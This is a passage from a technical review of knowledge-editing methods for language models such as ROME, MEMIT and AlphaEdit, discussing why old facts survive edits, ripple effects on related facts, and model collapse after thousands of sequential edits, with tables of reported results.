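Another way to undo edits is to discard the strongest components of the edited matrix. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses ROME's rank-one change, which leaves traces in the matrix that can identify the edited layer. According to *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026), Youssef and colleagues reversed edits by keeping only the weaker components, which suggests that the edit is mostly in the strong ones.

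### A strong signal in the stream

Holmov and colleagues attribute the survival of old facts to the strength of the edited block's output. They split the answer's logit into each block's contribution. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP block contributed 4.55 to the new answer, compared with the 0.13 it contributed to the old answer before the edit. Later attention blocks also contributed far more than usual. The original model gave the true answers an average probability of 4.5%, while the edited model gave the false ones 87%.

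The later MLP blocks behaved much as before, and Holmov and colleagues take this as a sign that those blocks still process the original fact. The excess in the attention blocks disappeared with the mask in place, and the MLP blocks after the edited one hardly changed. MEMIT makes a smaller change at each layer, but the changes add up to a similar excess in later attention.

Benz and colleagues describe a case that fits this account. They read the most likely next tokens from GPT-2 XL's stream after every layer, for a prompt about Elon Musk's birthplace. In the unedited model, the first sign of South Africa appeared among the top ten candidates at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. The edited model evidently did not retrieve the new fact the way the unedited model had retrieved the old one.

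The evidence for the strong signal seems good, at least on GPT-2 XL. On Llama 3.2, the edited block's contribution grew only modestly, and the excess appeared later, in the attention blocks of layers 19 to 21. The average probability of the answer rose there from about 0.002% to 0.02%, which is too low to call dominant.

Holmov and colleagues go further and argue that edits work through "overattention", meaning that later layers attend too much to the edited signal. This is harder to establish from their measurements, because an attention block's contribution grows if it attends more to the subject, but also if it attends as before and copies a stronger signal. They do cite earlier work that found excessive attention scores on edited subjects. The mask can't distinguish the two explanations, because it weakens the signal at its source, which should shrink everything that depends on it. A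 more direct test would keep the edited weights and hold the later attention scores at their pre-edit values.

### When the old answer comes back by itself

The old answer can also return without any change to the weights. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but the old one when certain text comes before the question. The paper uses three kinds of added text, all of which bring up the old answer in some way.

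On Llama 3 8B, the old answer came back in 38 to 62% of cases after ROME edits, depending on the kind of text. The range was 37 to 53% for MEMIT and 35 to 73% for AlphaEdit, although all three methods scored 100% on the plain question. Xie and colleagues had kept only cases in which at least one of three editing methods had already let the old answer return, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in general. They are more useful for comparing methods, and the old answer returned in some cases with every method tested.

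The old answer came in at the end of the prompt, through certain attention heads in late layers, rather than building up at the subject's last token, where ROME makes its change. When Xie and colleagues switched off the most prominent of these heads after ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, while the new answer's rose only from 16% to 21%. The heads are therefore only part of the cause.

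This is weaker evidence than the mask experiment that the old fact survives. The extra text mentions the old answer, so the late heads could be copying it from the prompt, and a model that had never learned the fact might do the same. One could test for copying by mentioning a wrong answer that the model had never given. Holmov and colleagues avoid this problem because their prompts don't contain the old answer.

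### What belongs to the stream and what belongs to ROME

ROME overwrites the edited block's output for the chosen key k\*, replacing Wk\* with v\*. It leaves the weights of every other block unchanged, including any that also help to recall the old fact.

The stream makes it easy for such a partial change to succeed because the blocks' outputs add up, so one strong contribution can outweigh many weaker ones without removing them. Suppose the untouched blocks together add 5 to the old answer's logit, and the edit adds 9 to the new answer's. If these are the only two possible answers, the new one gets a probability of 98%. But the old answer still has its 5, and it will return if something weakens the edit enough. If edits work this way, the redundancy that lets a model repair itself after losing a component would also preserve its old facts.

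The residual stream may not be necessary for this. In a plain chain of layers, the output of earlier layers couldn't bypass the edited one, but later layers could still have the old fact in their own weights and recall it whenever the vector they received identified the subject. All the models in these experiments had a residual stream, so we can't tell from them how much difference it makes.

ROME's search for v\* rewards a high probability for the new answer and an unchanged description of the subject, but it does not penalize an old fact that remains elsewhere in the model. The rank-one step then keeps the change to the weights small. A strong signal in favour of the new answer fully meets these requirements. Holmov and colleagues think this is also why edits so often fail to carry over to related facts.

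ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, and the mask brought it back only to 25.7. A batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits raised the same model's perplexity only to 17.9. The stream was the same in both cases, so most of ROME's damage came from the way it writes its change. ROME did much less harm on the newer models, raising perplexity from 9.46 to 9.59 on Llama 3.2 and from 7.43 to 8.07 on Qwen2.5. On Llama, the mask did more harm than the edits, raising perplexity to 10.14.

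MEMIT's gentler edits were still about as easy to reverse as ROME's. Spreading a change over several layers apparently prevents much of the side effect but doesn't erase the old fact. We would expect this if the survival of old facts depends on the objective, because both methods use the same one.

Ordinary training on new facts also optimizes only for new outputs, and it too can hide old facts without erasing them. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that after a model had learned twenty later facts in its weights, an original fact it now got wrong was still detectable in the probabilities it gave to possible answers. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), fine-tuning on new facts cut a model's accuracy on old ones to 17%. Removing only the part of the weight change that acted on a direction shared by the facts' keys restored accuracy to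 100%. After about 1,000 steps of training, the same removal raised accuracy only from 55% to 91%, so a small part of the old knowledge had been lost by then.

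## Ripple effects: facts that should change and facts that should not

Suppose an out-of-date model gives France as Lionel Messi's country of residence, and an editor changes this to the United States. Some other answers should then change, some should stay the same, and for some there is no clear right answer:

| Should change | Should stay | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of the country where Messi lives | Messi's place of birth | Which team Messi plays for |
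| The language most people around him speak | His mother's name | Whether he speaks English |
| The currency in his local shops | The capital of France | Where his children go to school |

An edit that changed only the answer to "Where does Messi live?" would be a failure, because the model would place Messi in the United States but still give Paris as the capital of the country he lives in.

Whether a consequence of an edit must be edited separately depends on how the model produces the answer. If the model finds the capital of Messi's country by retrieving his country and then that country's capital, editing the country is enough. If it learned the answer as a separate fact about Messi, the edit leaves that fact unchanged.

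Edits are hard to score when it is unclear whether a related fact should change. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, imagine an edit that gives the 1998 award for most valuable basketball player to Reggie Miller instead of Michael Jordan. The edit doesn't specify how Miller came to win, so it is unclear whether the fact that Jordan's team reached the finals that year should change too.

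### RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the first systematic test of such consequences, called RippleEdits. It has six criteria, which they illustrate by giving the musician Prince a made-up sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Four of them concern answers that should change:

- Logical generalization: Carminowe's siblings now include Prince.
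- Compositionality I: the professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's.
- Compositionality II: the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, now include Carminowe.
- Subject aliasing: Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name, has the same new sibling.

The other two concern answers that should not change. Preservation requires that Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling, and relation specificity requires that his mother is still the same person.

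The benchmark contains 4,000 edits across 54 relations, such as "mother" and "capital". Half of the edits add recent facts, a quarter change randomly chosen facts, and a quarter change facts about popular subjects. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions on average. Cohen and colleagues scored only edits that had succeeded, and only questions for which the model already had the necessary knowledge, so missing knowledge can't explain the failures.

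They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, a method that trains a second network to turn gradients into local edits, on models of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters. Average accuracy was only 38 to 66%. Aliases were easy, with at least 86.8% correct in every setting, but the other criteria were much harder. On GPT-2 XL, the averages over the three groups of edits were:

| Method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
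|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |

The last column is the most worrying, because the model answered all of these questions correctly before the edit and should have continued to do so. The same edits therefore failed to change some answers that should have changed and changed others that should not have. In a sample of 200 failures after ROME edits to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in only 20.5% of cases. In 45% it avoided answering, for example with "a mystery", and in the rest it gave a wrong answer or unrelated text.

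Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. This in-context editing beat ROME by 29 percentage points on LLaMA, averaged over the three groups. For popular subjects, it raised logical generalization from 22.0% to 57.2% and relation specificity from 20.6% to 78.0%.

Both kinds of edit use the same residual stream, so the stream can evidently convey many consequences of a new fact without destroying the subject's other facts. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because ROME has to fit the fact into the vector at the subject's last token. A fact in the prompt has its own token positions, each with its own vector, and attention can retrieve it when a question needs it.

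RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of the edit, so it can't show whether editing a model's answer about the capital of France also changes its answer about the population of Poland.

### Gradients that point the same way

The gradient of an answer's probability is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that probability fastest. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, measured how similar these directions are for two facts x and y:

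GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer x | question x), ∇P(answer y | question y))

The similarity between the gradients for x and y should matter because an edit that takes a small step of size η along the gradient for x changes the probability of the answer to y by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. ROME and MEMIT don't edit this way, yet GradSim, which measures this similarity, still predicted how well their edits carried over to related facts. The correlation reached 0.85 in tests on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

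For one MLP block's writing matrix at one token position, the dot product of the gradients splits into two factors:

(kₓ · kᵧ) × (gₓ · gᵧ)

Here k is the pattern of neuron activity, and g is the direction in the stream that would raise the answer's probability. The same two overlaps, in k and in g, determine an edit's side effects. We therefore can't tell from a high GradSim whether two facts are linked by shared neurons, shared directions in the stream, or both.

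Similar gradients can also cause an edit to produce wrong answers to related prompts. When Qin and colleagues changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the original and negated statements were very similar. When asked what language DiCaprio speaks, the edited models often answered "Syria" instead of "Arabic", and the gradient for "Syria" was again more similar to the edit's. By contrast, in Baichuan, a Chinese-English model, gradients in the two languages were nearly unrelated, and edits in one language often failed to carry over to the other.

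The negation error follows from where ROME makes its change. A token in these models can use information only from earlier tokens, so the model processes "Leonardo DiCaprio" the same way with or without a later "not". ROME adds the same vector at the name in both cases. Neuron activity there overlaps completely, and a wider stream wouldn't reduce the overlap. Later blocks would have to combine the vector correctly with "not", and ROME doesn't train them to do so.

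The same applies to "Leonardo DiCaprio speaks". If the added vector strongly favours "Syria", it may favour it whatever the question is about. This could also explain why edits damage a subject's other facts. The overlap may be only partial when the relation comes before the name, as in "The mother of Prince is".

However, GradSim did not correlate significantly with changes in the facts that should have stayed the same, so it is a better guide to wanted changes than to side effects.

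### Representation shattering

In a real language model, nobody can list every fact an edit should not change. Nishi and colleagues avoided this problem by training a small transformer on an artificial world. The world has 2,048 entities, arranged in three rings, each containing all the entities in a different random order. In each ring, every entity has eight relations, which point to the neighbours one to four steps away in either direction. That makes 24 relations and 49,152 facts.

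The training text consisted of random walks around the rings, for example an entity, a relation and the entity that relation leads to. The two-layer transformer learned the facts with 94 to 99% accuracy, depending on the ring. It was 79 to 94% accurate at combining two relations in ways it had not seen in training. When the researchers plotted its internal vectors for the entities, the vectors also formed rings.

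They then used ROME to change single facts, moving the correct answer one to four steps along a ring. Such an edit may require changes to other facts in the same ring, but it should leave the other two rings unchanged.

To measure the damage, they recorded the distance between every pair of entity vectors in a matrix D, before and after the edit, and computed

R = ‖D(after) − D(before)‖ / ‖D(before)‖

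where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Suppose three entities are all at distance 1 from each other, and an edit moves one of them to distance 2 from the other two. Each pair appears twice in the matrix, so R is √4/√6, or about 0.82.

| Steps between old and new answer | Change in accuracy, edited ring | Change in accuracy, untouched test ring | Average R, test ring |
|---|---|---|---|
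| 1 | −1.5 points | −1.8 points | 1.8 |
| 2 | −67.0 points | −67.0 points | 21.9 |
| 3 | −77.1 points | −76.1 points | 26.5 |
| 4 | −77.9 points | −77.9 points | 28.7 |

Nishi and colleagues call this distortion representation shattering. Editing one fact out of 49,152 could ruin most of the model's knowledge, including knowledge of rings unrelated to the edit. Even edits that corrected a mistake reduced accuracy by about 22 points on average. For these edits, R explained about 90% of the variation in the accuracy loss. The other methods they tried also distorted the vectors more when the new answer was further away.

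Nishi and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to superposition and to weights that serve many facts at once. That is plausible, but their model's residual stream was only 24 dimensions wide, with about 85 entities per dimension. By the Welch bound, 2,048 directions in 24 dimensions must include a pair that overlaps by at least 0.20, far more than the 1/64 typical of a 4,096-dimensional stream. The paper doesn't report the same edits at different widths, so the experiment can't show whether the fragility comes from sharing the stream or from the stream being so narrow.

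The loss rose from under 2 points at one step to 67 at two, even though the stream, its width and the editing method were the same. ROME's side effects grow with the size of the vector it adds, and a more distant answer probably requires a larger vector. Overlap may determine which facts an edit affects, and the size of the edit may determine how badly it affects them.

Larger models show a milder version. Llama 3 8B represents the months of the year as a ring, and Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to make 36 false edits to its month arithmetic. The ring became more distorted, and accuracy on a general reasoning test fell further, as the false answers moved from one month to three months away from the true ones. They found something similar in Mamba, which doesn't use attention. But Mamba also has a residual stream, so this result doesn't show what happens without one.

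### Predicting the damage from the stream

Before making an edit, an editor would like to know which other facts it might disturb. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, found that edits tend to disturb facts whose internal vectors resemble that of the edited fact, even when the facts are unrelated. Retraining the model on the most disturbed facts reduced the damage by about 55% compared with the best existing editing method, in the same model with the same residual stream.

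In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how much editing one fact would affect another from the cosine similarity between two vectors, one for each fact. Each vector was the residual stream at the last token of the fact's subject, at one middle layer. They then edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with five methods and measured how much the models' outputs changed on other facts, using 1,000 pairs of edited and unedited facts for each model.

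The rank correlation between similarity and output change was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. A separate comparison of layers gave lower correlations for Llama 3, from 0.62 to 0.71. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of output changes, which can make the correlation look stronger than it would be for typical facts.

They mapped 11,427 facts in this way and linked those with a similarity above 0.7. In GPT-J, Kate Winslet's citizenship was linked to 1,257 other facts. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. Similarities this high are far above those between random directions. But some of the similarity may come from components that most vectors in the stream share, so a high value needn't mean that two facts have much specific content in common.

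This is the most direct evidence so far that overlap in the stream is correlated with side effects, but Baser and colleagues stress that it is only a correlation. It also doesn't show that the side effects occur because all the layers share the stream. Even in a network where each layer passes its output only to the next, two subjects with similar vectors will activate similar neurons in the edited block and so receive much of the same edit.

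### Planning for the neighbours

Most editing methods choose a new output for one fact, and researchers check the effects on other facts only afterward. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects for five such methods on GPT-J. On average, the model correctly updated 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same.

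They argue that both failures come from the same weight change, so an editor has to plan for them together. Suppose two related facts have keys k₁ and k₂ and need the new values v₁ and v₂. A single edited matrix Ŵ has to satisfy

Ŵ(k₁ − k₂) = v₁ − v₂

If two keys are only 0.1 apart and their values are 2 apart, the matrix must stretch that difference 20-fold, and it will also stretch any other fact's key that points partly in the same direction. The JNO method therefore chooses the values for a group of related facts jointly. It penalizes values that lie far apart when their keys are close, and it penalizes large changes more heavily when a fact's key resembles the key of something that should stay the same. If the planned values still don't produce the right answers, JNO does not make the edit.

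| RippleEdits, Llama 3 8B | Best of nine other methods | JNO without refusals | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited fact correct | 99.2% | 98.9% | 96.2% |
| Logical generalization | 63.1% | 66.4% | 72.1% |
| Relation specificity | 58.7% | 66.5% | 72.4% |

The scores cover every requested edit, including the roughly 4% that JNO refused. Refusals may raise the score in the last row, since they can't damage the facts that should stay the same, but JNO beat the other methods on both kinds of related fact even without refusals. The comparison is fairly direct because the other methods received the same lists of related facts. JNO improved on them without changing the architecture, so at least part of the problem lay in how earlier methods planned their edits. More than a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

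JNO also needs a list, made in advance, of which facts should change and which should stay the same. It builds this list with logical rules from outside the edited model. Huang and colleagues report that 92.5% of the lists were valid in an audit of 200 RippleEdits edits, but an editor can't plan for a consequence missing from the list.

### Edits spread too far, unlearning too little

*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared editing and unlearning on knowledge arranged in a hierarchy, from broad topics such as the DNA double helix to details such as the year of its discovery. The study covered 13 models with 1 to 123 billion parameters, mainly using AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning. Editing tended to alter related facts that should have stayed the same, while unlearning often failed to remove facts that depended on its target. On open-ended questions, changes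 spread too far in 35% of cases after editing and 15% after unlearning. Forgetting was incomplete in 20% of cases after editing and 35% after unlearning.

They link this contrast to changes in the weight matrices. Editing mostly rotated the directions a matrix uses and changed their strength only slightly, whereas unlearning mainly weakened some directions without reliably rotating them towards new ones.

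The contrast may reflect these two methods more than editing and unlearning in general. Luo and colleagues trained the unlearned models to give a replacement answer, so their unlearning was close to editing. Many of the changes also hardly worked, so they had little effect to spread to other facts. Across the Llama 3 models, accuracy on four-choice questions was roughly 20 to 35% after editing and 16 to 23% after unlearning, when guessing would give 25%.

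In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. They used a program to generate 352,961 questions from Wikipedia articles at increasing distances from the topics in WMDP-Bio, a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Accuracy fell much less on questions about the closest topics than on the original test questions, which fits the claim that unlearning spreads too little. But accuracy also fell on distant topics. Some methods did lasting damage at every distance, while others did less harm further away.

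Unlearning can therefore fail to change some facts that should change while also changing others that should not. The gap close to the target may be partly due to the questions, since the Wikipedia questions could be easier than the original ones or depend on more widely known facts.

The pattern of damage depended much more on the method than on the model. One method, ELM, gave nearly the same curve on four models, including Yi-34B, whose stream is 1.75 times as wide as Llama 3 8B's. If width were the main cause of the damage, Yi-34B should have been damaged somewhat less. But the test is weak, because the extra width would reduce typical overlaps by only about a quarter.

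### Which failures need a shared stream?

A plain list of facts has no residual stream, but it would fail many of the RippleEdits tests. If one line gives Messi's country of residence and another gives the capital of the country he lives in, changing the first line doesn't update the second unless a rule connects them. Missing ripple effects are therefore not evidence that the residual stream is the cause, and giving separate facts separate channels could make the problem worse.

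But changing Messi's residence in such a list could never alter his mother's name. Side effects need some overlap between facts, and a neural network has several places where that can occur:

| Failure | Possible in a plain list? | Possible in a network without a shared stream? |
|---|---|---|
| A separately stored consequence stays the same | Yes | Yes |
| The new answer also appears after "not" | No | Yes, if the edit acts before the network has processed "not" |
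| Another fact about the same subject changes | No | Yes, if both facts use the same neurons |
| A block misreads the edit as a different feature | No | Yes, but only the next layer reads the edit directly |

None of these failures strictly requires a shared stream. A shared stream could still make the last one more common, because every later block reads the edited vector directly and could misread it. The experiments so far don't show how large this effect is, since all the edited models had a shared stream.

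Experiments on the artificial rings could help show whether edits damage other rings because the stream is too narrow or because it is shared. One could train the same small transformer with streams of several widths, then with a separate stream for each ring, and repeat the edits. If the untouched rings stayed intact in the wider models, width would be the main problem. If they stayed intact only with separate streams of the same total width, that would be much stronger evidence that sharing is the problem.

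## Thousands of edits in a row

Facts keep changing, so developers would need to edit the same model repeatedly. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT usually ruin a model after dozens or hundreds of successive edits. One explanation is that overlaps too small to matter in a single edit add up. But newer methods keep models of the same design working after 10,000 edits, so much of the collapse must come from the way the older methods edit.

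### How small overlaps add up

Suppose every edit changes a block's output for its own key by a vector of length 1, and these vectors point in unrelated directions. Another fact receives a share of each vector equal to the overlap between the two keys. For random keys in d dimensions, that overlap is typically 1/√d, as it is for random directions in the stream. The disturbances partly cancel, so after N edits their total is about

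√N × 1/√d = √(N/d)

| Edits | d = 4,096 | d = 16,384 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.56 | 0.78 |

A value of 1 means that the accumulated disturbance is as large as a deliberate edit. The right-hand column is the better baseline for ROME and MEMIT because their keys are patterns of activity across the 16,384 neurons in one of GPT-J's MLP blocks, not vectors in its 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

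Real keys are not random, so this is only a baseline. If 1,000 overlaps of 1/64 all had the same sign and the added vectors all pointed the same way, the total would be 15.6 instead of 0.49.

### The interference term

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the exact disturbance for ROME's rank-one update. After n edits, the writing matrix is the original one plus n such updates:

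Wₙ = W₀ + Σ Λᵢ (C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by the key k of a fact that nobody edited gives the change in the block's output for that fact:

Wₙk − W₀k = Σ p(kᵢ, k) δᵢ

where p(kᵢ, k) = (kᵢᵀC⁻¹k) / (kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ) and δᵢ = vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ

Here δᵢ is the change that edit i makes for its own key, and p, the share that reaches the other fact, is the same fraction as for a single ROME edit. If the other fact was itself edited, the sum includes only later edits, so the oldest edits accumulate the most interference. Damage from earlier edits can also make later changes larger, because δᵢ depends on the current weights.

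Because p contains C⁻¹, overlap must be measured in a "whitened" space. Multiplying every key by C^(−1/2) rescales neuron activity so that no direction is more active than another on ordinary text. In the two-neuron example used for ROME, C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, so whitening halves the first neuron's activity. The edited key (1, 1) becomes (1/2, 1), and the other key (1, 0) becomes (1/2, 0). Their dot product is 1/4 and the edited key's squared length is 5/4, so p, the ratio of the two, is again 20%.

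Hu and colleagues measured p between 128 facts in 11 models, from GPT-2 Small to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Most values were close to zero, but every layer of every model had some that were not. They conclude that overlap weakens as models grow, mainly because the distribution's kurtosis rises. Kurtosis measures how far a distribution combines a sharp peak with long tails, and it would stay the same if every overlap were halved. Their lists of the most strongly overlapping pairs in the first layer are more direct evidence:

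| Model | Highest p | 20th-highest p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.07 |

In GPT-J, seven pairs of facts overlapped completely, including pairs about the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky, and about Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1. Hu and colleagues think the model treats these facts as closely related. A simpler explanation is that the subjects in each pair end in the same token. GPT-J's first MLP block processes a token before attention has added anything from earlier tokens, so these subjects would have exactly the same key. If this is right, the overlaps don't come from a lack of room and should shrink in the later layers that ROME edits.

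Size is not the only influence. The Llama 2 models had more overlap by this measure than some smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models.

Hu and colleagues kept editing GPT-J with ROME, and the probability it gave to unrelated facts fell until it no longer produced them. They call superposition the fundamental reason long runs of edits fail. The formula shows that edits wouldn't interfere inside the edited block if the whitened keys were all at right angles. But it doesn't show that interference must become large, because that also depends on the size of each δᵢ and on C, which ROME never updates to protect the facts it has already edited.

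### Projecting edits away from old facts

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict each change to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. Find the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. The eigenvalue of each one measures how strongly the facts use that direction.
3. Discard every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01, and build a matrix P that projects onto the rest.
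4. Replace each weight change Δ with ΔP, choosing Δ to fit the new facts while disturbing earlier edits as little as possible.

If the remaining eigenvalues were exactly zero, ΔPK₀ would be zero and the block's output for all 100,000 facts would not change. In practice the eigenvalues are only small, so the protection is approximate.

Suppose an old fact has the key (1, 0) and a new one has the key (0.6, 0.8). A rank-one update along the new key, with no correction for C, applies 60% of the change to the old fact. AlphaEdit uses only the second coordinate, so it leaves the old fact unchanged. But that coordinate of the new key is only 0.8, so the weight change has to be 1.25 times as large to have its full effect. If that coordinate were 0.1, the change would have to be ten times as large.

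Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits from CounterFact, in batches of 100:

| Share of test cases | Llama 3 8B before | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | GPT-J before | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer ahead of the old one | 7.9% | 65.7% | 98.9% | 16.2% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| The same, with the question reworded | 10.6% | 64.7% | 94.2% | 18.6% | 95.5% | 96.4% |
| Right answer ahead for similar subjects | 89.5% | 51.6% | 67.9% | 83.1% | 63.6% | 75.5% |

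AlphaEdit also preserved Llama 3's general language abilities through 3,000 edits, while the older methods had destroyed most of them by 2,000. Accuracy on similar subjects (last row) still fell by more than 20 points on Llama 3, because the projection protects only directions that the sampled facts use strongly.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main results at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to about 0.1. At around 5,000 edits, all four models they tested did no better than chance at preferring the new answers, and they suggest that the unused directions may fill up at that point. But GPT-J's score for preferring the new answers was back at 97.8% after 10,000 edits. Further editing shouldn't repair a ruined model, so the result at 5,000 may be an evaluation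 error, which they don't rule out.

AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3 after only 2,000 edits. Gemma 2 normalizes each MLP block's output before adding it to the stream, which may rescale the edit in a way the method doesn't account for. These models have residual streams too, so a method's success seems to depend on finer details of the model's design.

### When edited layers dominate the stream

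Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, found a cause of collapse that does involve the stream's additive design. They made 10,000 edits to layers 4 to 8 of Llama 3 8B. The norm of the edited matrices, which measures the overall size of their weights, doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT. Larger matrices add longer vectors to the stream. Before editing, layer 8's MLP block contributed 1% of the total length of the vectors added by all blocks. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT, and the five edited blocks together reached 85% with MEMIT.

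Each block reads a normalized copy of the stream, so a very long vector from one block makes all the other contributions smaller. Suppose the other blocks' outputs add up to a vector of length 10, and an edited block adds a vector at right angles to it. If the edited block's vector grows from length 1 to length 30, the stream's length grows from about 10 to about 32. After normalization, the other blocks' outputs are about a third as strong as before.

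Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking" because the edited layers override the rest of the model. The term fits MEMIT's 85% much better than AlphaEdit's 7% for one layer. In a plain chain of layers, a long output vector couldn't outweigh the other layers' contributions in this way, because the layers' outputs aren't added into a running sum.

The growth comes from the editing method, and Gupta and colleagues reduced it with ENCORE, which makes two changes to MEMIT. The first stops the search for a new value as soon as the new answer is the most probable one in every test context. Without this rule, Llama 3 gave edited facts an average probability of 77%, compared with 49% for facts it had learned in training. The second penalizes the squared distance between the edited matrix and the original.

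| Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits | New answer ahead | Reworded question | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| MEMIT with the norm penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.7% | 63.4% | 52.9% |

ENCORE kept the model's scores on six general language tasks close to their original level. The improvement supports the norm explanation but doesn't prove it, because the penalty also limits changes to the matrix that interfere with other facts without making the output longer.

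### One at a time or all at once

MEMIT can insert 10,000 facts in a single step without ruining a model, yet it fails when the facts arrive one after another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that this difference is avoidable. They derived an update that gives the same matrix after each edit as solving for all the edits so far in one batch. For equal weighting of old and new facts, it simplifies to

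W(new) = W + (v − Wk) kᵀA⁻¹

Here k and v are the new fact's key and value. A starts as K₀K₀ᵀ, the matrix that represents existing knowledge, and gains a term kkᵀ with every edit, so it includes the keys of all earlier edits. The original MEMIT leaves those keys out when it edits in sequence. The keys and values also come from the unedited model, so damage from earlier edits doesn't affect them.

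Liu and colleagues derived upper limits on how much the matrix can grow. The limit rises in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, and logarithmically for methods that only protect earlier keys, as AlphaEdit does. It stays constant for the batch-equivalent update. These limits assume that the keys and the required changes stay bounded, which stops being true once a model begins to collapse.

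In tests on Qwen3 8B, 10,000 edits made one at a time left general abilities nearly intact. MMLU accuracy was 72.5% after 1,000 edits and 70.5% after 10,000. The success rate on CounterFact was still 91.3%, but it was only 49.0% for reworded questions. Locality, the share of questions that the edits should not have affected and that kept their original answer, was 8.8%.

Locality had already fallen to 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits, so most of the loss came before the next 9,000. This measure is apparently much stricter than checking whether the right answer stays ahead of one alternative, so it isn't comparable with the figures for similar subjects above. Still, a model can avoid collapse while changing its answers to most of the questions an editor wanted to leave alone.

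The comparison is strong evidence that overlap alone doesn't explain collapse. Changing how the updates were computed prevented it, even though the stream, the width and the facts stayed the same. However, the match with batch editing is exact only when each edited layer has its own fixed targets, so it doesn't fully carry over to methods like MEMIT in which one layer's edit affects the next.

### Letting the model write its own answer

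Many editing tests give the model the correct answer's earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. If the answer is "New York City", the test supplies "New York" and gives the model credit for predicting "City". *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every method it tested did worse when the model had to generate the whole answer itself, and the weaker methods declined the most.

The same is true after long runs of edits. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* compares AlphaEdit with its own method, GLIME, after 1,000 edits made one at a time:

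| Share correct | Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | Llama 3.1 8B, GLIME | Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit | Qwen2.5 7B, GLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited question, earlier tokens supplied | 91.2% | 93.7% | 98.6% | 95.8% |
| Edited question, free answer | 60.4% | 83.0% | 20.1% | 77.2% |
| Reworded question, free answer | 51.4% | 80.0% | 38.9% | 81.2% |
| Unrelated question unchanged, free answer | 20.9% | 37.9% | 51.3% | 36.4% |
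| Question that needs several facts | 7.9% | 18.4% | 8.1% | 16.8% |

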